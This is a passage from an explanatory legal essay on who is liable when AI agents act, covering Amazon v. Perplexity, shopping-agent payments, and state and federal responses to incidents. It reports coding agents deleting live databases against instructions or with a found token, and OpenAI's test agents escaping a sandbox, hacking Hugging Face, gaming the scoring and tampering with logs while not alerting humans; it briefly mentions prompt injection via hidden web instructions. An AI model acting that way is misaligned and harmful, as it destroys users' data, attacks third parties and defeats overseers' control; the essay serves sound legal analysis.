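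Under the ruling, if the Assistant ordered eight pairs of shoes when a shopper had asked for one, the shopper, not Perplexity, would have entered Amazon's site. Whether she must keep the shoes and whether Perplexity must compensate her would still depend on her contracts, payment law and perhaps negligence. No shopper was a party to the case or had complained to the court about a purchase.

The ruling may also not protect other agent developers. Many agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which has worked on its own virtual computer since 2025, run on the developer's computers instead of the user's. Websites receive requests directly from the developer's systems when these agents visit, whereas Perplexity's servers did not send such requests. The judges also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one accessing the website.

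Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that a test based on where the software runs will not last, because two agents could run the same errand for two shoppers and only one of the developers would count as a hacker. Wu would instead let the developer share the user's permission when the agent is carrying out the user's task, but not when the developer uses the user's login for a project of its own, such as collecting prices for a database.

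This is a better guide to whether anyone did wrong, and it fits the ordinary law of agency, but it is harder to apply. Amazon can see the requests that reach its servers but not the shopper's instructions, so it might have to sue to find out on whose behalf an agent was acting. Wu concedes this but replies that Amazon could obtain the rest of the evidence during the lawsuit.

### Amazon's best case

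Amazon's strongest argument is that the owner of a store decides who may act inside it. Its lawyers pointed out that Perplexity's servers chose each step the Assistant took in password-protected parts of the site, so they were not a passive conduit. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. If a shopper sent a hired assistant into a physical store, the manager could ask the assistant to leave, and the shopper's consent would not change that. One of the judges, Eric Tung, made a similar comparison at the June hearing, as Stockopedia reported: "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. He also warned that much depended on choosing the right analogy, and he joined the ruling against Amazon.

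Amazon also made a security argument. Criminals can hijack an AI agent, for instance by planting hidden instructions on a web page, to reach customers' private data, and a store cannot watch for this if it does not recognize agents. After losing, Amazon warned that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

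The security argument is a stronger reason for agents to identify themselves than the judges recognized, but it is a weaker reason for treating an unidentified agent's developer as a hacker when the shopper has lawfully logged in and wants the task done.

### The case for Perplexity

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store. The judges did not rule on the comparison. According to Courthouse News, Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see. Amazon also has a competing interest, because its "Buy for Me" feature places orders on other retailers' websites for its customers.

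Outside supporters were more concerned about the anti-hacking law than about Perplexity. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged the judges to reverse Chesney's ruling. EFF says it often advises developers who fear prosecution or lawsuits under this law just for making tools that open websites in new ways. Under Amazon's theory, a company could turn an unwelcome browser into a hacking tool by sending its maker a letter. This concern is well founded because people can also go to prison for violating the statute Amazon is suing under.

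In comments accompanying McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that courts have struggled with such questions for decades. In one older case, judges held that cable customers, not the cable company, made the copies when they pressed record on a system the company ran remotely. In another, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers get scarce seats. Goldman wonders whether a site like Ticketmaster would have a claim only against the brokers under the new ruling.

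### What Amazon can still argue

The case continues in the trial court. On August 18 Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The most obvious of several other possible claims is breach of contract, because a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn has already succeeded with such a claim against the data company hiQ. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorization. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

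Amazon's terms bind its customers. To use them against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company had accepted them itself or had wrongly induced customers to break them, a tort called interference with contract. Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case servers. In California that claim generally requires some harm to the computer system, and it would be hard to argue that one shopper's clicks cause any.

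Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use such agents, as its terms allow, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done this to any user of the Assistant. Amazon pays legal fees to sue Perplexity, but it would lose customers by closing their accounts.

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that the behavior of Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If Amazon can prove that those servers contact its own directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. The amended complaint relies mostly on contract claims.

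The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had earlier said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. A technical block requires no ruling about access, so Amazon could act against Muse within weeks of its launch.

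### Two deleted databases

Perplexity's users wanted what the Assistant was doing. Coding agents have caused the opposite problem by destroying data that their users needed.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, spent several days building an application with an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

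Lemkin described all this publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit began automatically separating each customer's test database from the live one, so that an agent working on new code would not touch real records. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

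The loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was more serious. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the incident, which happened while he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

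Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. Railway's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups along with the live database, because Railway kept both on the same volume. The newest separate copy was about three months old.

Customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane and his clients pieced the bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions made that way no longer took effect immediately.

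When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and news reports treated the list as a confession. But a model's account of its earlier behavior is poor evidence of what caused it, and the record of commands is far more useful. The record shows that each party could have prevented the loss. Cursor's agent acted on a guess, Crane had left a powerful token within its reach, and Railway let a single command destroy both the data and the backups.

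### Why these losses produced apologies

Neither deletion led to a reported judgment, partly because the damage was mostly temporary. Lemkin lost time, and PocketOS and its clients lost time and some business, so a lawsuit could easily have cost more than it recovered.

Contracts would have reduced a claim further. AI companies usually supply their products "as is", exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap any remaining liability. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025, for example, excluded liability for lost data and capped total liability at the fees a customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's consumer terms set the cap at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if an agent had erased years of work.

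A claimant suing in contract must also identify a contract that covers the claim. Crane was a customer of Cursor and Railway, and used Anthropic's model through Cursor. The car rental businesses were PocketOS's customers, so they had no obvious contract with any of those three companies. They could have sued for negligence, but American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial loss when the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage. The most likely defendant was PocketOS, whose contracts may have limited what the businesses could claim.

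Liability caps do not stop every claim. California, for example, does not let a company limit its liability for fraud or for willfully injuring someone. But a careless design is neither, and nobody accused Cursor or Replit of intending to destroy data. Crane's chances would have been reduced further because Cursor and Railway could each have blamed him for leaving the token in the file.

Publicity was quicker, because Masad had a commercial reason to answer Lemkin within days: other customers were reading the posts and deciding whether to trust Replit with their data. The resulting changes also protected those customers, which a settlement might not have done. But the changes were voluntary, so Replit could withdraw them and its competitors did not have to copy them. The SEC enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital, but PocketOS's suppliers faced no comparable rule limiting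 the damage a single command could do.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

In an early example of an unwanted purchase by an AI agent, OpenAI's Operator spent $31, including fees and a tip, on a dozen eggs in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, had asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it placed the order without asking him to confirm. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed. No widely reported ruling has yet decided who must pay for such a purchase, probably because most are too small to litigate and stores will often take the goods back.

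American payment law protects consumers better against thieves than against AI agents acting for them. If a stranger steals a credit card, the cardholder is liable for at most $50, and a similar limit applies to debit cards if the owner reports the loss promptly. Both limits cover only unauthorized payments, and a payment does not count as unauthorized if the consumer benefited from it. A shopper who receives eggs that an AI agent bought has arguably benefited.

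The debit card rules contain another obstacle for the shopper. A consumer who gives a card to a relative is liable for everything the relative spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to an AI agent. The shopper could reply that the rule refers to a person, not software. That reply might not help, because if the agent is only a tool, the shopper probably made the payment. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning supports this view, although its ruling does not apply to payments.

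Contract law gives the shopper limited help. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with a store's automated system if the system gave no chance to correct it. This rule fits a shopper who types 10 instead of 1, but it is much less clear that it covers a mistake by the shopper's own agent.

European consumers have a simpler remedy, because they can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, whether a person or an agent chose the goods. The right does not cover food that spoils quickly, so it might not have helped with the eggs.

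Payment companies and AI developers have concentrated on proving what the shopper authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records of the user's instructions and of the purchase. Under the standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed, the store remains the merchant of record, the seller that normally handles refunds and disputed charges. These systems could settle many factual disputes. If a shopper's signed instruction allowed up to $80 for running shoes and the agent paid $300, the record would prove that the agent had exceeded its limit. The shopper, the store and the agent's developer would still need a rule or contract to determine who absorbs the extra $220.

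## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the legal response

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test for its own purposes, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents that bought eggs and deleted databases were working for customers who had chosen to use them and accepted the suppliers' terms, but Hugging Face had done neither.

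### What happened

To measure accurately how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment whose only link to the outside was one internal service. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, by OpenAI's account, they did so because Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

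The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, and announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

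METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behavior. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the main figures at a Senate hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI started about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorized and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

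Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They spent the following days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, in part by tampering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

Calling the break-in one decision by a machine is a simplification, because hundreds of agents each took some of the steps, and at least one identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. The human decisions are easier to identify. People at OpenAI decided to run the test and remove the filters. They also decided to resume testing on July 7, two days after taking a compromised internal service offline, according to a complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging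 Face Breach* (2026). The lawsuits are mostly about those decisions.

METR and Redwood studied a period that OpenAI had defined, July 7 to 13. The federal accident investigators in Uber's Tempe crash could set their own scope, but no public body has a similar role for AI.

### Why California's frontier AI law required no report

California already had a law on serious AI incidents. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 1, 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

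- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
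- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have hurt anyone or caused damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only deception could have triggered a duty to report it. OpenAI's agents did try to hide what they were doing, but this happened during an evaluation, and KQED treats the exclusion for evaluations as a reason why OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in.

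The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A state lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply because the test was not meant to elicit log tampering. The state would find it harder to show the required material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that agents cheating on a test do not make a disaster with 50 victims more likely, and the developer makes that judgment first.

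Legislators had imagined something like the break-in, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But they set the threshold for harm so high that an attack on one company falls far below it.

A report would not have informed the public either, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. California's data-breach law does lead to public notices, but it puts the duty to notify on the company that held the data. If the agents had taken personal information, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, would have had to notify the people affected.

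Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it under industry pressure.

### A nonprofit sues under the computer-access law

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff against OpenAI, but it had not sued when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for this.

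LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. The law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue under it, and LASST had no stake in Hugging Face's machines. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. That law covers almost any unlawful business practice, so a claimant can use it to sue over a breach of another statute.

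The Unfair Competition Law also requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other groups and the public about the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny. The argument that this time counts as a loss has a good chance, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy sue the insurer. The court required the group to have a genuine existing mission and not to count time spent preparing the lawsuit.

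Private claimants cannot recover damages under this law, so LASST asks for an injunction. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, directly or through agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that Whitmer hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

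An order in those words would mostly forbid conduct that is already illegal. It might not even cover a repeat of the July break-in, because OpenAI says it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face. The advantage would be in enforcement, since a judge can punish a company for disobeying an injunction without a new lawsuit.

OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

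### Who accessed Hugging Face?

In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit held that the shopper, not the agent's developer, accessed the store. In the July break-in, no separate user directed the agents. OpenAI set the task, ran the agents and wanted the results, so if an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit put it, OpenAI was the one using it. A state court may disagree with federal judges about a California statute, but on this point the Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps LASST.

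It does not help show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon intends it to go there, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. The law usually treats a company as knowing only what its people know. LASST's complaint, as quoted by Lotz, alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out, so carelessness is not enough.

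What OpenAI's staff knew in the weeks before the attack is therefore important. According to LASST's complaint, agents reached the internet by May 26 and took control of the internal service on June 26. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7. If staff understood in early July that agents had already been outside the sandbox, restarting without a better barrier looks close to willful blindness. It looks like carelessness if they thought they were repairing a faulty service. Internal messages would probably show which it was.

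LASST also relies on the agents' reasoning. METR found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", and that they did not try to notify a human. This proves little about OpenAI, because treating an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge would be a novel step for a judge. The reasoning might matter more if people at OpenAI had read it at the time.

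LASST cites AB 316, which bars companies from pleading that an AI acted autonomously. The law would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents alone were the hackers, but LASST must still prove knowledge. The law also refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face much more directly than they harmed LASST.

The federal anti-hacking law would be at least as difficult to use, because it requires intentional access. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* how the law applies when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The law also rules out civil claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face could still sue for ordinary negligence, but, like PocketOS's clients, it might find courts reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

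### California's public nuisance suit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and its affiliated nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

Bonta's claims fit a state plaintiff better than the computer-access law fits LASST. An attorney general does not have to show that the state lost money. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and misleading practices as well as unlawful ones, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring of its tests. He could win on that allegation without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew where the agents were.

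Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim, because the interference must normally be substantial and affect a community or a considerable number of people. The break-in affected one company and was over in days. Bonta therefore argues that OpenAI's way of testing is the nuisance, because it puts at risk anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta's examples include unauthorized access to foreign government databases that hold health information, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own infrastructure.

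The figure of 80 "loss of control" incidents comes from the state's description of what OpenAI told it. The term could cover anything from an attack on another company to an agent opening a website it should not have reached, so the figure does not mean 80 break-ins. If most of the incidents were minor, the figure is better evidence of poor supervision than of danger to the public. Still, the state had no way to learn of them until it investigated, although it requires carmakers to report individual crashes by driverless cars.

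California judges have taken both broad and narrow views of public nuisance. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it while knowing the danger, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 a trial judge rejected a similar claim against makers of opioid painkillers. A judge could distinguish the paint case because OpenAI was not selling its experimental models. But OpenAI controlled its own tests and could stop them, while the paint companies had no control over the houses where their paint was used.

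### What the state wants from OpenAI

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to end the practices he describes and to abate the nuisance, which means removing its cause. He also asks for restitution of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, the profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the total could be far larger. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Orders on how OpenAI runs its tests would probably still matter more to the company than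 a fine.

California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He writes that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This part of the case may be the simplest to prove, and all of Cruise's fines were for similar failures to disclose information.

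OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

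### Was the break-in foreseeable?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment that it did not monitor closely enough.

The best evidence for him may come from Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI employee and the company's first security hire. Herbert-Voss wrote to KQED that people at OpenAI had discussed what would happen once models could hack through the infrastructure around them to reach their goals, which is roughly what happened in July 2026. The sandbox also shows that OpenAI expected its agents might try to get out, but it shows that the company took a precaution too.

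OpenAI can reasonably argue that it could not have foreseen the scale of the attack. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate this way before, and nobody had particular reason to expect Hugging Face to be the target. But courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the victim or the exact sequence of events, and hacking is about the most predictable harm an escaped hacking agent could cause.

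Pusateri's point that every lab has this problem supports an argument that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, which matters if a court measures reasonable care by industry practice. But OpenAI can hardly claim to be surprised by a problem that all its competitors have noticed. Cohen and colleagues note that about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations.

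METR found that some agents recognized their conduct as unethical but alerted nobody. This finding is more useful as evidence of what developers can now expect than of what OpenAI knew, because it gives them a published reason to expect that relying on a model's own sense of right and wrong will not be enough.

METR released its report on August 26, according to Bot Mutiny, so it can't show what OpenAI should have expected in July. It will be evidence of what the next company in a similar case should have expected.

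### Letters, subpoenas and more lawsuits

Officials began to act two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Some of their steps compel OpenAI to do something, but most do not.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reported August 4 | Fifteen state attorneys general demand that it preserve evidence and halt the testing | No order, but destroying evidence after such a letter is risky |
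| September 28 | Florida asks a court to block model development without independent oversight | None unless a judge agrees |
| September 29 | LASST sues | Must answer the suit; no order on its conduct |
| September 30 | California serves an investigative subpoena | Must respond or object in court |
| Reported September 30 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into several AI companies | The FTC can demand documents and testimony |
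| September 30 | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | None |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits sue five AI companies | Must answer the suit; no order on its conduct |
| November 16 | California sues | Must answer the suit; no order on its conduct |

Iowa led the letter from the attorneys general, all of them Republicans (Park, 2026, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*). The signatories also told OpenAI not to retaliate against employees who report unlawful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show the testing was safe. They argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. OpenAI was testing the model internally, although the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes it as "released". The difference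 matters because consumer law mostly concerns what companies sell and what they tell their customers.

Florida made its request in a lawsuit it had filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. The break-in gave the state a stronger argument for an urgent order.

The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies concerns possible harm to consumers. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices but generally cannot fine a company for a first breach. It usually obtains an order, often by agreement, and seeks penalties if the company later breaks it, so OpenAI might pay nothing at first even if the inquiry succeeds.

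The suit by Public Citizen and three other nonprofits goes furthest, accusing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in, then lists incidents from other months involving other companies, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data behind a paywall. "Defendants must be stopped," the groups write. Whitmer is one of their lawyers.

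Suing five companies lets the groups avoid the complaint that they are singling out OpenAI, but it makes their task harder, because a judge can more easily order one company to fix the test environment that failed than decide how safe an entire industry must be. The groups also quote the companies' own warnings about AI, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence that any particular practice today is unlawful.

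### The Senate hearing

On September 30 a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on "rogue" AI. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Hawley asked why the ordinary rule, "if you break it, you pay for it," should not apply.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, answered that existing law already offered some options, including negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He saw the main gap in criminal law, where statutes traditionally require proof of what a person intended. An autonomous agent can do something that would be a crime if a human hacker did it, even though no human intended it. Ohm told Liu that without new legislation the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

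He urged Congress to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Courts would then not have to decide what a defendant knew or intended in those cases. Unless Congress defined critical infrastructure broadly, the rule would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the hearing. The break-in injured nobody and hit a platform for sharing models.

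Senators also disagreed about how much the United States should restrain its companies. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised a problem that liability rules alone cannot solve. Nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept secret, and California learned of the 80 only by asking.

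### What is still only proposed

Members of Congress have introduced several bills in response to the break-in. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced one together, and Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced another. Two others are the AI Kill Switch Act and the CLAIM Act. Hawley was already a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 proposal to apply product liability to AI systems. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

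The federal response also includes an executive order and an industry accord. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on private companies, and an order does not normally give an injured company a right to sue. The promises companies make by signing an accord can gain legal force indirectly, because a company that publicly commits to a safety practice and does not follow it may be misleading the public. Bonta's case against OpenAI already rests partly on that idea.

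New legislation would probably not settle who is legally responsible for the July break-in. American courts presume that a statute applies only to later conduct unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, and the Constitution forbids punishing someone under a criminal law passed after the act. The judges in San Francisco will therefore have to apply laws that were already in force when the agents left their sandbox, most of which were written long before AI agents existed.

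## Whether single cases really change the law

By early December 2026, almost five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in had led to lawsuits, subpoenas and bills but no new rule for AI developers. Most of the earlier cases took years to change anything, and some never did.

### How long the law took

In the table below, a change is binding if it applies to people beyond the original dispute, and the date given is when it was adopted. Some changes came after a case but were not caused by it.

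| Machine's decision | First official finding | First binding change that followed | Time between decision and change | Who paid | Individual convicted or disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Staff report, September 2010 | Circuit breakers, June 2010 | 5 weeks | Nobody, for the crash itself | A trader, for spoofing |
| Knight Capital's orders, August 2012 | SEC order, October 2013 | Regulation SCI, November 2014 | 2 years 3 months | Knight | No |
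| Michigan's fraud findings, from October 2013 | State review, 2016 | Lower penalties, December 2017 | 4 years 2 months | Michigan | No |
| Robodebt, from July 2015 | Tribunal decisions, by May 2017 | Court declaration for the whole class, June 2021 | 5 years 11 months | Australian taxpayers | Workplace discipline |
| Workday's screening, from 2017 | None | None | | Nobody | No |
| Quoine's trades with B2C2, April 2017 | Trial ruling, March 2019 | Appeal ruling, February 2020 | 2 years 10 months | Quoine | No |
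| Uber's Tempe crash, March 2018 | Accident report, November 2019 | Federal crash-reporting order, June 2021 | 3 years 3 months | Uber | The safety driver |
| SCHUFA's credit score, by October 2018 | EU court ruling, December 2023 | The same ruling | Over 5 years | Nobody | No |
| Tesla's Key Largo crash, April 2019 | Jury verdict, August 2025 | None | | The driver; Tesla is appealing | No |
| Air Canada's chatbot, November 2022 | Tribunal decision, February 2024 | California's AB 316, October 2025 | 2 years 11 months | Air Canada | No |
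| Cruise's dragging, October 2023 | Permit suspension, October 2023 | California's AB 1777, September 2024 | About 1 year | Cruise | No |
| Hangzhou chatbot's promise, June 2025 | Judgment, December 2025 | None | | Nobody | No |
| Perplexity's shopping on Amazon, 2025 | Injunction, March 2026 | Appeal ruling, August 2026 | 9 months from the lawsuit | Nobody | No |
| Replit and PocketOS deletions, 2025 and 2026 | None | None | | Mostly the customers | No |
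| Google's false summary, January 2026 | Injunction, May 2026 | None | | Nobody | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | None | None | | Nobody | No |

A binding change followed ten of the 16 cases, after a median of almost three years. The fastest change came from a regulator that already had the power to act. But having that power did not guarantee a binding change. NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, left its safety assessments voluntary after the Tempe crash. Officials usually explained what had gone wrong before the law changed, but the SEC approved its circuit breakers almost four months before its staff published an account of the flash crash.

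If anyone paid, it was usually the company or public body that ran the system. The amount paid had little to do with the effect on the law. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion but has not yet led to a statute on automated decisions, while lawmakers in another country cited the case that cost Air Canada C$812.02.

Courts convicted only two people, Uber's safety driver and a trader whose offense was his own deceptive orders. No executive, official or engineer at an organization that ran one of the other systems has been convicted over it.

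### Would the rule have come anyway?

Whether a case changed the law depends on what the law would be if the machine had worked properly. Nobody can observe that directly, but lawmaking produces dated documents, such as consultation papers, drafts, staff analyses and amendments. Four checks on those documents rule out many supposed causes.

1. Look for a draft that is older than the incident. The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, four months before the flash crash, so the crash can at most have hastened it. California proposed to treat hiring vendors as employers' agents two months before the Workday ruling. The EU's new product liability rules are also older than the incidents with AI agents that people now connect with them.
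2. If there was no draft, look at how quickly officials acted and whether an older idea was available. Nobody had proposed the 2010 circuit breakers before the crash, and the SEC approved them within five weeks. But American exchanges had used market-wide halts since the late 1980s, after the 1987 crash, so the SEC was extending a familiar tool to single stocks. The crash probably brought forward a rule that regulators might have adopted later.
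3. Ask whether the new rule would have applied to the incident. Regulation SCI followed Knight's failure but exempts ordinary brokers such as Knight. It fits the botched share launches at BATS and Nasdaq better, so Knight was probably only one of several causes.
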